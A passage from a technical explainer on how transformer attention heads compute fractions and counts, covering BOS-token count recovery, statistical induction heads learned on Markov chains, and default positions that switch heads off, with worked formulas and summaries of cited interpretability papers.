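To test for a majority, the next layer subtracts one half from the fraction and checks whether the result is positive. Here it is 0.1, so most of the tokens are 1s. The margin can be much smaller in a longer text. With 101 tokens, 51 ones give a fraction of 0.505 and 50 ones give 0.495, so the next layer has to distinguish two numbers that differ by about 0.01. In general, changing one token from 0 to 1 raises the fraction by $1/n$.

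The scores must also be close to equal. If tokens with the property score higher than the others by $\delta$, a true fraction $p$ comes out as

$$\frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a true fraction of 0.5 is measured as 0.525, and any text with more than 47.5% ones passes the majority test. Random differences between scores cause much less error if they are unrelated to the property, because they largely cancel out over a long text.

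### What the division discards

The strings 10 and 1100 both contain 50% ones, so a head with uniform attention writes 0.5 for each. Dividing by $n$ removes the information that 1100 has twice as many ones as 10.

Giving the zeros and ones different scores doesn't help. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved this for transformers that have no positional encoding and no causal mask, the rule that stops a token from reading later ones. Take any destination token, and let $a$ be its score for a zero and $b$ its score for a one. If the string has $n_0$ zeros and $n_1$ ones, the zeros together get a weight of

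$$\frac{n_0 e^a}{n_0 e^a + n_1 e^b} = \frac{1}{1 + (n_1/n_0)\,e^{\,b-a}}$$

The counts appear on the right only as the ratio $n_1/n_0$, which is 1 for both strings. After the first layer, the zero in 10 therefore has the same vector as each zero in 1100, and the same is true of the ones. MLP layers map equal vectors to equal vectors, so the same argument applies to the second layer and every layer after it. Such a model can't output different counts of ones for the two strings.

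Both assumptions matter. With a causal mask, uniform attention gives running fractions of 1 and 0.5 for 10, and of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 for 1100. A second layer that averages these gets 0.75 for the first string and 0.79 for the second, so the model can now distinguish them. But the same calculation gives 0.67 for 1010, which has as many ones as 1100. The mask adds information about order as well as length, while a count should depend only on length and proportion. Barbero and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes counting hard to learn from data, because the model has to learn that a huge number of orderings have the same count.

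They link the argument to Gemini 1.5's poor counting. The 2024 model often answered 100 for long sequences. The result is weak evidence about the softmax because Gemini has a mask and positional information, and the tests didn't separate the effect of normalization from other causes.

### Comparing counts with a marked first token

A BOS token at the start of the text is enough to break the tie between 10 and 1100. Each string has exactly one BOS token, so ones now make up 1/3 of the first string and 2/5 of the second.

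The BOS token also gives the model a measure of length. Number it 0 and the tokens after it 1, 2, 3 and so on. Position $i$ can then read from $i + 1$ tokens. If a value coordinate is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for everything else, uniform attention writes

$$\frac{1}{i+1}$$

This value is 1/3 at the end of the first string and 1/5 at the end of the second. The model has no positional encoding, but each position now holds a number that identifies it.

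In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) used this number to translate a formal language, temporal counting logic, into softmax transformers. A formula in this logic is true or false at each position of a text. It can refer to the current token, count the positions so far where another formula holds, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". An example is "so far there have been at least as many ones as zeros".

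To compare two counts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, the transformer doesn't need to recover either of them. Uniform attention writes $C_1/(i+1)$ and $C_2/(i+1)$, which have the same denominator, so the larger fraction belongs to the larger count. The difficulty is the small margin. Counts are whole numbers, however, so $C_2 - C_1$ is either at least 0 or at most −1. Adding one half moves it to at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. In the fractions, the corresponding step is

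$$\frac{C_2 - C_1 + 0.5}{i+1}$$

An MLP can compute this from the two fractions and $1/(i+1)$, then clip the result to $\pm 0.5/(i+1)$. This leaves only two possible values, one for "true" and one for "false", which layer normalization rescales to +1 and −1. In Yang and Chiang's construction, the MLP clips all the other coordinates at the same limit, so a single rescaling restores every true-or-false value at that position. The clipping also destroys the counts, which are no longer needed.

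In a majority test on 101 tokens, with zeros as $C_1$ and ones as $C_2$, the expression is 1.5/102 when there are 51 ones. The MLP reduces this to 0.5/102, or 0.0049. With 50 ones, the result is −0.0049. Rescaling turns these results into +1 and −1, the same gap as in a text of three tokens.

A layer can use the results of earlier layers. For example, a string of brackets is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string `())(` meets the first condition but fails the second at its third bracket. One layer marks each position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. The next layer counts the marks and rejects the string because there is one. Yang and Chiang proved that a transformer can evaluate every formula in the logic this way, on texts of any length,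 with at most one layer for each level of nested counting in the formula.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, so rounding can erase a difference of one token in texts of more than a few hundred tokens.

Yang and Chiang also proved, in the other direction, that temporal counting logic can express everything that a transformer computes with a causal mask, fixed-precision numbers and no positional encoding. Together, the two results mean that a transformer with only uniform attention and exact arithmetic can reproduce the behaviour of any such model, however uneven that model's attention, though it may have to be much larger. The logic doesn't seem able to test whether two a's are next to each other, because counts over all the tokens so far give little information about which tokens are neighbours.

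### Averaging over a selected set

To predict the next token, it helps to know how often each token has followed the current one, which does depend on neighbours. A head can measure this by averaging over a chosen set of source tokens instead of all of them. If $m$ of the $n$ source tokens have a score of $\beta$ and the rest have a score of 0, each of the $m$ gets

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{m\,e^{\beta} + n - m}$$

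For large $\beta$, this is close to $1/m$, and the head outputs the average over the chosen tokens.

In the text A B A C A B A, the current token is the last A, and the tokens that followed earlier A's are B, C and B. A head that divides its attention equally between these three tokens and copies them writes 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, which are the frequencies with which B and C have followed A so far.

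The head depends on an earlier layer because a token's own embedding contains no information about the tokens before it. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and copies it into the residual stream. The second-layer head can then use the current token as its query and the copied previous token as its key. The score is high when they match, so the head attends to tokens that came directly after an earlier A. This is a version of the induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds an earlier copy of the current token and promotes whatever followed it.

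With $\beta = 5$, the three matching tokens in the example get 99% of the attention. If a share $p$ of the source tokens match, their total weight is $p\,e^\beta/(p\,e^\beta + 1 - p)$. This doesn't depend on $n$, so attention doesn't disperse in longer texts as long as matches stay equally common. With $p = 0.01$, the matches together get only 60%, so rare tokens need larger scores. If the current token has never appeared before, no source token matches and all the scores are zero. The head then averages over the whole text, and its output gives each token's overall frequency.

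### Learning Markov chains in context

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found that small transformers learn this method. They generated training texts from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Most of the chains had two or three symbols, and the texts were 100 tokens long. Each text came from a new chain with randomly drawn probabilities, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the text instead of memorising them.

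For chains drawn in this way, the standard estimate of the probability that symbol $j$ follows symbol $i$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is how often anything has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of symbols. In the example, with three symbols, the estimates are 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C. The head's plain average gives 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The added constants matter when there are only three observations, but hardly at all after 300.

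Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The models came close to the best possible predictions, and the attention patterns in both layers matched the method described above. Edelman and colleagues called the result a statistical induction head because it outputs frequencies instead of copying a single continuation.

The models learned in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they predicted each symbol according to its overall frequency in the text, which uniform attention can measure. After a long plateau, they quickly switched to using how often each symbol had followed the current one. The intermediate stage seems to have slowed them down. Models trained on chains whose overall frequencies carried no information learned much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

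One-layer models never learned more than overall frequencies, even with eight times as much training. A later theoretical paper, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), cites a proof that a single layer can do the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer model.

Edelman and colleagues also studied a simplified model without a softmax. It adds up the matching tokens instead of averaging them, so in the example it would output 2 for B and 1 for C, or 4 and 2 in a text with twice as many matches. This model also learned to select the right tokens, so the selection doesn't depend on the softmax's division. The division turns the counts into frequencies.

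Edelman and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial texts and left open how far their findings carry over to natural language. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that they assumed unlimited training data and didn't explore how well the models cope with a different distribution of chains. The assumption about data is important because a model trained repeatedly on the same few chains might memorise them instead of learning to estimate. The criticism about distribution is only partly fair, since they did test their models on two other kinds of chain.

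### Matching more than one token

In a chain of order $k$, the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, so the head should average over tokens that followed earlier occurrences of that sequence. Edelman and colleagues found that models with three heads per layer could learn chains of order two, while models with a single head did no better than they would using only the current symbol.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, got a different result by training for longer. Their models had one head per layer, plus the MLPs and layer normalization that the earlier models lacked. The two-layer models learned chains of order four, and the three-layer models learned chains of order eight, the highest order the researchers tried.

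They also proved that three layers with one head each are enough for any order. The first layer has to summarise the last $k$ tokens in one vector. A uniform average would give half A and half B for both A B and B A, so the construction uses weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 and so on, starting from the most recent token. A B then becomes 0.75 A + 0.25 B, and B A becomes 0.25 A + 0.75 B. The second layer summarises the $k$ tokens before each position in the same way. The third compares the two summaries by the angle between them and gives the highest score to exact matches. If the scores are large enough, the head averages over these matches alone.

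*What One Cannot, Two Can* reduced the requirement to two layers with one head each. For first-order chains, it also proved that gradient descent finds an induction head in a simplified model.

The results for higher orders show that suitable weights exist, but they can be extreme. Suppose $k = 4$ and the last four tokens are all A. Their summary has a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with the summary of an earlier sequence that differs only in its most recent token, compared with 1 for an exact match. To give the exact match ten times as much attention, the head would have to multiply the similarities by about 7,000. The success of the trained models therefore doesn't imply that they use this construction.

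### What a frozen pattern keeps

Freezing the attention pattern of a uniform head doesn't change its output if the text's length stays the same. The weights are $1/n$ whatever the tokens are, so the head was already linear, and the frozen version still gives the right fraction when tokens are swapped for others. It fails only when the text grows, because each of $n + 1$ tokens should get a weight of $1/(n+1)$.

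The induction head is different, because the text determines which tokens it averages. Suppose an analyst freezes both layers on A B A C A B A, with a second-layer weight of 1/3 on each of the second, fourth and sixth tokens, and then changes one token:

| Change | Frozen head | Recomputed head |
|---|---|---|
| None | B 2/3, C 1/3 | B 2/3, C 1/3 |
| Fourth token from C to B | B 1 | B 1 |
| Fifth token from A to B | B 2/3, C 1/3 | B 1/2, C 1/2 |
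| Last token from A to C | B 2/3, C 1/3 | A 1 |

The frozen head still averages correctly when the change affects only what it copies, but it fails when the change affects which tokens belong in the average. In the third row, the sixth token no longer follows an A, so it drops out of the average and the two remaining tokens get 1/2 each. Changing the fifth token caused this, even though the second-layer head gives that token no attention before or after the change. In the last row, only one token follows an earlier C, so it gets all the weight.

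## How a head recovers a count from normalized weights

Averages measure what fraction of a text a token makes up, but some tasks need the count. In the histogram task, a model outputs, for each token in a text, the number of times that token occurs. For A B A C A, the correct output is 3, 1, 3, 1, 3. Every position can attend to the whole text, including later tokens.

### Why attending to copies loses the count

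The obvious method is for each token to attend to all copies of itself, including its own position, and add them up. If copies have a large score, $\beta$, and all other tokens a score of 0, each of the $c$ copies gets a weight of about $1/c$, as in the induction head. The copies all have the same value, $u$, so the head writes

$$c \times \frac{1}{c} \times u = u$$

The head writes the same vector whether the text contains one A or thirty.

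Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) made this argument in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* and tested it on grids of coloured cells. At each cell, the model had to output how many cells shared its colour. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on grids of up to 6×6 cells and tested them on larger ones.

| Model | Accuracy on 6×6 | Accuracy on 10×10 | Accuracy on 20×20 |
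|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax and layer normalization | 32% | 25% | 31% |
| No softmax, layer normalization in the attention module | 99.97% | 81% | 34% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the model with neither operation, a cell gave about 0.23 to every cell of its own colour, however many there were. The total is about 0.7 for three such cells and about 1.4 for six, so the next layer only has to multiply by a constant to recover the count.

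The second row suggests that layer normalization mainly hurts on larger grids and that the softmax caused the failure at the training sizes. The comparison is imperfect because the models without a softmax also had a simpler feed-forward part. Ouellette and colleagues used inputs that contained only coloured cells, and one extra token is enough to recover the count, so their conclusion that standard transformers can't learn to count in a way that generalizes is too strong.

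### A BOS token that matches every query

Put a BOS token at the start of the text and give it the same score, $\beta$, as a matching token. The head now divides its attention between $c$ copies and the BOS token, so each gets $1/(1+c)$. If one value coordinate is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for everything else, the head writes

$$w = \frac{1}{1+c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{1}{w} - 1$$

| Copies | What the head writes |
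|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.0476 |
| 21 | 0.0455 |

The MLP after the head can turn this number back into a count. Yang and Chiang's construction also used a BOS token, but only to compare two counts. Here the model recovers each count separately. (A BOS token whose value is zero can instead serve as an off switch.)

The copies of A add nothing to this coordinate directly and affect it only by enlarging the shared denominator. If we freeze the attention pattern on a text with three A's, the whole 0.25 appears as a contribution from the BOS token, which is the same in every text. Changing one of the other A's to a B then leaves the output at 0.25, whereas recomputing the pattern gives 0.33.

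The formula assumes that tokens that don't match get no attention at all. In a text with $n$ tokens after the BOS token, the $n - c$ that don't match add 1 each to the denominator, and the MLP's formula gives

$$\frac{1}{w} - 1 = c + (n - c)\,e^{-\beta}$$

With $n = 100$, $c = 20$ and $\beta = 5$, the result is 20.54, which rounds to 21. Raising $\beta$ to 6 lowers it to 20.2. To keep the error below one half, $\beta$ must grow with the logarithm of the text's length. If all texts have the same length, the error depends only on $c$, and the MLP can correct for it.

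### Selector width in RASP

The BOS method goes back to RASP, the programming language on which RASP-L is based. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP program uses selectors, which are tables of true and false entries showing which source tokens each destination token attends to. A selector's width at a destination is the number of source tokens it selects there. In the histogram task, the selector picks the source tokens that match the destination token, and its width is the answer.

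RASP can only average over selected tokens, so Weiss and colleagues compute the width, meaning the number of selected tokens, from averages. Their program adds position 0 to the selection, averages a value that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, and takes the reciprocal. If position 0 holds a BOS token, the program then subtracts 1.

Without a BOS token, position 0 holds an ordinary token that may belong in the count. The program then needs a second head to check whether the original selector included position 0, and it adds 1 if so. In "hello", each "l" selects two positions. Adding position 0 makes three, so the head outputs 1/3, and subtracting 1 from the inverse gives 2. The "h" selects only position 0, so the same steps give 0, and the program adds 1 to get 1.

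The condition can be anything a selector can express. Weiss and colleagues sort a list of distinct numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each one, which gives its place in the sorted list. For the smallest number, the selector matches no other number, so the BOS token gets all the attention and the count is 0.

They also trained ordinary one-layer transformers on the histogram task, with 26 possible tokens and texts of up to 100 tokens. With a BOS token, a single head reached 100% accuracy, and its attention pattern resembled the program's. Without a BOS token, models with two heads averaged 99.9% and models with one head averaged 91.9%. A single head still did fairly well, so the program's head count is not a strict minimum, and there are other ways to count with one head.

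### A tag on the query's own position

A destination token always matches itself, so its own position can replace the BOS token. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a construction called CountAttend, where the model only has to count how many times the last token appears in the text. The position encoding gives the value vector an extra coordinate, which is 1 at the last position and 0 everywhere else. The last token attends equally to all $c$ of its copies, including itself, so this coordinate comes out as $1/c$. Three copies give 0.33, and the MLP inverts this without subtracting 1.

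The tag has two disadvantages compared with the BOS token. It can't represent a count of zero, because the destination token is always included in the count. Also, when every token must output its own count, each position needs a tag that the MLP can distinguish from the others, because a single shared tag would be present on every copy and the weights would add up to 1 again.

### How precision limits the count

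As the count rises, the readings crowd together. With a BOS token, the readings for $c$ and $c + 1$ copies differ by

$$\frac{1}{c+1} - \frac{1}{c+2} = \frac{1}{(c+1)(c+2)}$$

The readings for one and two copies differ by 0.17, but those for 20 and 21 copies differ by only 0.002. If the model can distinguish readings that are $\varepsilon$ apart, it can count to about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A resolution of 0.001 is enough to count to about 30, and counting to 1,000 requires a resolution of one in a million.

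Floating-point numbers do better because their spacing gets finer near zero. The relative difference between neighbouring readings is $1/(c+2)$, so the limit depends on the number of significant digits. In bfloat16, the first two counts that share a stored value are 189 and 190, since 1/190 and 1/191 both round to about 0.00525.

Errors in the weights usually matter before rounding does. A small relative error in the BOS weight produces an error in the count that is about $c + 1$ times as large. If the weight is 1% too low, a true count of 20 comes out as 20.2, and a true count of 100 comes out as 101.

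The inversion also gets harder as the counts grow. Yehudai and colleagues state that an MLP with ReLU activations, which computes functions made of straight segments, needs a width proportional to $n$ to invert $1/c$ for every count up to $n$. That is right if the result must be exact, because a straight segment can meet the curve at no more than two points. If the result can be rounded to the nearest whole number, the MLP needs fewer segments. One segment can cover all counts from $c_1$ to $c_2$ as long as $\sqrt{c_2} - \sqrt{c_1}$ is less than 1, so counting to 10,000 takes about 100 segments.

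A model that outputs one logit per possible count can avoid the inversion altogether. If $z$ is the head's reading and $z_k$ is the reading that $k$ copies would give, the model can set the logit for $k$ to

$$2 z_k z - z_k^2$$

This is a linear function of $z$, and it is largest for the $k$ whose $z_k$ is closest to $z$. A single number from the head is therefore enough, though the output layer still needs a separate row for each count. The margins between logits are small, so the output layer has to scale the logits up a lot. On a text with 20 copies, for example, the logit for 20 exceeds the logit for 21 by only $0.002^2$.

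### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

The methods so far compare the destination token with each source token. A model can also measure the frequency of every token in the vocabulary and then look up the frequency it needs. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) calls these approaches relation-based and inventory-based counting.

For inventory-based counting, give each token its own dimension, so that A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). Uniform attention over A B A C A gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The MLP then has to pick out the entry for the current token. It can do this with one hidden neuron per vocabulary item, which computes

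$$\max(0,\; h_i + x_i - 1)$$

where $h_i$ is the fraction for item $i$ and $x_i$ is 1 if the current token is item $i$ and 0 if not. At an A, the three neurons give 0.6, 0 and 0. Multiplying by the text's length, 5, gives the count of 3. The attention layer does very little here, and the MLP does the selecting. It also has to know the length, which the average leaves out.

*Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* compares several small models that differ in how they mix tokens. When each vocabulary item has its own dimension, the cheapest solutions are:

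| How the model sets the weights | Softmax | Method | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | With or without | Inventory | One per vocabulary item |
| Dot products | Without | Comparison | One |
| Dot products | With | Inventory | One per vocabulary item |
| Dot products and a BOS token | With or without | Comparison | One |

Models with fixed attention weights must keep an inventory because those weights can't depend on whether two tokens match. Dot products without a softmax produce a total that grows with the number of matches, so a single hidden neuron is enough to extract the count. With the softmax, the matches average out to the same vector for every count, so the model needs an inventory and a larger MLP. Adding a BOS token makes the single-neuron method possible again.

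The softmax also has an advantage when the embedding has fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has items. Five coordinates that are each 1 or −1 give 32 different vectors. The dot product of such a vector with itself is 5, and with any other it is at most 3. Without a softmax, the dot products with other vectors add up and distort the count. The softmax can suppress their contribution if the model multiplies the scores by a large enough factor. A few extra coordinates distinguish the BOS token. For 32 items, the paper's formula for this design gives eight dimensions, while the inventory above needs at least 32.

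These constructions show what each design can do, but training won't necessarily find the most efficient one. The method the trained models learned depended on the details of their architecture.

### When the vocabulary is larger than the embedding

Yehudai and colleagues proved that an inventory is exact if the number of dimensions, $d$, is at least the vocabulary size, $m$. With fewer dimensions, tokens have to share directions. Suppose four tokens share two dimensions, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). Then A A A C C and A B B D D both add to (1, 0), although the first has three A's and the second one. When $m \geq 2d$, any choice of embeddings gives an error on some texts that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

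CountAttend avoids this problem because its scores only have to separate matches from non-matches, which takes a number of dimensions that grows with $\log m$. However, it needs larger scores and a wider MLP for longer texts.

They also proved a limit for transformers of any depth. Take a text with $N$ copies of one token, followed by a single query token. The right answer is $N + 1$ if the query token is the same as the others and 1 if it isn't. In a crowded embedding space, some two tokens must have similar vectors, and a model that responds smoothly to its input gives similar answers for both. Its error on at least one such text is no less than

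$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{K R}{m^{1/d} - 1}$$

where $R$ bounds the length of the embeddings and $K$ measures how strongly the network can amplify small differences. As the vocabulary grows, the second term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches $N/2$.

We can learn little from the crowding argument about how crowding affects real language models. Two vectors of length at most $R$ are never more than $2R$ apart. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the argument gives a tighter bound than $2R$ only if the model has fewer than 16 dimensions, and real models have hundreds or thousands.

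Finding the count of the most frequent token is harder for a single layer, which would have to track every token's count at once. Yehudai and colleagues proved this with texts in which no token repeats within either half. The highest count is then 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't. To distinguish these cases, the attention heads must carry enough information about the first half to the last position. The product of dimensions, heads and bits of precision therefore has to grow in proportion to the vocabulary size or the text's length, whichever is smaller. A second attention layer helps because the first can count each token and the second can use a soft argmax to find the largest count.

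Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 items. The error relative to the expected count rose steadily with vocabulary size until the models did no better than guessing the average. Models with more dimensions, layers or heads continued to beat that guess at larger vocabularies. The researchers describe a sharp transition at $d = m$, but the steady rise doesn't show one. Relative error is also a strict measure for large vocabularies. With 50 tokens and 512 possible items, the average count is about 0.1, so an average error of 0.1 counts as 100%.

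Yehudai and colleagues then asked four language models from 2024, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to count how often a token appeared in a text and answer immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 did much worse as the texts got longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 Mini did far better, although their errors also increased. The researchers attribute the better results to these two models' training on code, mathematics and synthetic logic data, but the models also differ in many other ways. The test measured only the models' answers, so we can't tell from it whether crowded embeddings caused the errors.

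### Several heads with the same job

A trained model may also spread counting over many heads. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) asked whether such heads divide the work or all do the same thing. They trained a one-layer model with 16 heads, no MLP and no positional encoding. The model had to decide whether a sequence of 0s, 1s and 2s contained more 1s than 0s, then output an end-of-text token.

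The researchers fitted a separate linear classifier to each head's output. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate for about half the heads, so those heads' outputs contained nearly everything needed for the decision, while accuracy was close to chance for about 40%. The heads with accurate classifiers attended about equally to 0s and 1s, and at most a tenth as much to 2s. When 0s and 1s get equal attention, the decision is the earlier majority test, with a threshold of one half.

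Somewhat unequal attention works too, because it only moves the threshold. When the researchers removed all attention to the 2s and set the ratio of attention between a 0 and a 1, every head performed almost perfectly at ratios from 0.1 to 10. At more extreme ratios, the outputs for different counts are closer together. If a 0 gets 1,000 times the attention of a 1, then 50 zeros and 51 ones give the 1s a total weight of 0.00102, while 51 zeros and 50 ones give them 0.00098.

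The BOS token's weight falls as the rest of the text grows, which is how the BOS readout works. Its contribution is therefore not quite constant, as Zsámboki and colleagues assumed when they left it out of this analysis because every text has exactly one BOS token.

The heads' outputs were largely redundant, but the model's own output layer needed all 16 heads for perfect accuracy. When the researchers kept one head and set the others to zero, the output layer did no better than chance for all but one head. Single heads pushed the model strongly towards one answer or the other, and these biases cancelled out only when enough heads were present. The researchers attribute the biases to the second task, which was to end the text.

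A majority test depends only on a ratio, so it avoids most of the difficulties of recovering a count. A model trained on this test with at most 100 zeros and 100 ones remained almost perfect on texts with 151 to 200 of each. By contrast, when Yehudai and colleagues trained models to output exact counts on texts of 50 tokens, the error rose steeply as soon as the texts got longer.

### Counts inside language models

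Studies of larger models have found that the count is often present inside the model even when the answer is wrong. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text. Together, five heads in the first layer predict 93% of the variation in the count ($R^2 = 0.93$), and eleven heads in the first two layers predict 97%. Each first-layer head writes almost along a single direction, but the sum of their outputs traces a curve on which different positions stand for different counts, so no single attention weight has to encode the whole range.

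*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear readout recovered the count at all four depths tested, most exactly in the early layers. On mixed sequences, however, the models didn't pass the count on to the output. Interventions also showed that the step that produces the answer doesn't use the direction the readout found, so information a researcher can extract is not always in the form the model uses.

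*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes counting errors to routing, meaning the count doesn't reach the output. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) cites a similar result for counting characters, in which the early and middle layers encode the right number and later layers suppress it. Normalization in the attention heads can't be the main cause of the errors in these cases, because the count is still present after it.

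Models can also count step by step in written reasoning, which changes what the heads need to do. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) follows 32 heads through training. Heads in shallow layers learned to attend broadly to the items when the model had to answer immediately, while heads in deeper layers learned to attend to specific items when it could reason first. Attending to one specific item requires a large score gap, but not an accurate reading of $1/c$. Written steps don't always help, however. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 reason step by step, it still failed on longer texts, often because it lost its place or inserted items that weren't there.

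## Default positions that switch a head off

A head that looks for names has nothing useful to read in a text without any, but its attention weights must still add up to one. If every score is equally low, the head spreads its attention evenly and writes a blend of irrelevant tokens into the residual stream. It can avoid this if one position always has a fairly high score and a value vector close to zero. When no other position scores higher, the head attends to that default position and writes almost nothing.

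### A constant threshold

Suppose the BOS token is the default position, with a score of $b$ and a value of zero, and the text contains one other token, with a score of $s$. That token's weight is

$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + e^b} = \sigma(s - b)$$

This is the earlier threshold formula with the BOS token as the only competing token, so the threshold is $b$. If every query gives the BOS token the same score, the threshold is the same in every text. The table uses $b = 5$ and a content token that would raise some logit by 6 if it received all the attention.

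| Content token's score | Weight | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.12 | +0.7 |
| 5 | 0.50 | +3.0 |
| 7 | 0.88 | +5.3 |
| 10 | 0.993 | +5.96 |

A head can produce a steady $b$ by reserving one dimension for it. Every query has the same positive number in that dimension, the BOS token's key has a positive number there, and all other keys have zero.

The threshold can be set so high that only an exact match exceeds it. For example, 100 vocabulary items can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each item's point used as both its query and its key. Two copies of an item then have a dot product of 1, and two neighbouring items have 0.998. If the reserved dimension gives the BOS token 0.999 and the head multiplies every dot product by 10,000, a match scores 10,000, the BOS token 9,990 and the nearest mismatch about 9,980. This takes only three dimensions but requires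 very large scores. Each token also matches itself, so the head needs a mask that hides the current position. With the mask, it attends to an earlier copy of the current item if there is one, and to the BOS token otherwise.

Several weak matches can together cross the threshold. If $m$ tokens each have a score of $s$, their total weight is $\sigma(s + \log m - b)$. With $b = 5$ and $s = 3$, one token gets 0.12, three get a total of 0.29, and eight get a total of 0.52. Eight weak matches therefore turn the head on about halfway, as one token with a score of 5 would. If they all carry the same information, the effect on the output is also the same.

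Irrelevant tokens can add up in the same way. With $b = 5$, a hundred tokens with a score of 0 take 40% of the attention from the BOS token. Keeping their total to 1% requires $b = 9.2$, or 13.8 for 10,000 such tokens. A default position is therefore subject to dispersion like any other source token.

When the head is on, the content tokens still compete with each other. Two tokens with scores of 10 get about half the attention each, not 0.993 each. The full output is

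$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} u_j}{e^b + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the sums leave out the BOS token. The term $e^b$ does the job of the constant in divisive normalization.

In trained models, the default position's value is small but not zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that the length of a head's output is at most the weighted average of the lengths of the values. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that in the median head of a GPT-2 Medium model, the vector the BOS token would contribute is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If such a head gives the BOS token 95% of its attention, the BOS token adds a vector about as long as the other tokens could add with the remaining 5%. But the BOS token's vector is the same in every text, so later layers can treat it as a constant.

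### A head that looks for the same category

GPT-2 Small has a head with a clear fallback of this kind. Head L1H5 (layer 1, head 5, both counted from zero) follows three rules:

- A token attends to other tokens in its category. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "Friday".
- It doesn't attend to itself, to other copies of itself or to spelling variants such as "RED" for "red".
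- If the text has no other member of its category, it attends to the BOS token.

The head's attention pattern depends on the identity of the tokens. The pattern hardly changes when the position embeddings, or the output of the previous attention layer, are replaced with their averages. The token embeddings and the first MLP supply nearly all the information the head uses.

The score between two token vectors $x$ and $y$ is a product $x^\top W y$, where $W$ combines the query and key matrices. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part. The skew-symmetric part always contributes zero to a token's score for itself, and the symmetric part alone reproduces the head's behaviour. One can write the symmetric part's contribution as

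$$\sum_i \lambda_i \,(p_i \cdot x)(p_i \cdot y)$$

where the $p_i$ are perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) and the $\lambda_i$ are their strengths (eigenvalues). Directions with positive eigenvalues raise the score of tokens that resemble each other, which produces the first rule. Directions with negative eigenvalues lower a token's score for itself, because $(p_i \cdot x)^2$ is never negative, and this produces the second rule.

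The second rule requires negative eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues were zero or positive, the score of $x - y$ with itself could not be negative, so the score between "cat" and "dog" could not exceed the average of their scores with themselves. The two words could then not both score higher with each other than with themselves.

Of the 64 eigenvalues examined in this head, 33 are negative. That count alone is weak evidence, since about half of a random matrix's eigenvalues would also be negative. A better test is to multiply the negative eigenvalues by 0 or −0.5, which makes tokens attend more to themselves but leaves the categories intact.

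The eigenvalues don't explain the BOS token's score, but the third rule requires it to be lower than the score of a different token from the same category and higher than all other scores. In a toy version, a shared category adds 6 to the score, a shared identity subtracts 4, and the BOS token scores 4. For "cat", the scores are then 6 for "dog", 2 for "cat" itself and 0 for "red".

| Source token | Weight in "BOS red cat" | Weight in "BOS dog cat" |
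|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| red or dog | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| cat (itself) | 0.12 | 0.02 |

### The Bigram-Backcopy task

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) used an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy to study why training produces default positions. They call a head dormant at a destination token if it adds little to the residual stream there, and active if it adds a lot.

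Each text in the task begins with a BOS token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next character depends only on the current one, with bigram probabilities taken from Shakespeare. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next character is always a copy of the one before the trigger. For example, if a text ends in "he", the next character must be "h".

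Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and one MLP on this task, and its predictions were close to the best possible. At triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. At other characters, it mostly attended to the BOS token, whose value vector had become the smallest.

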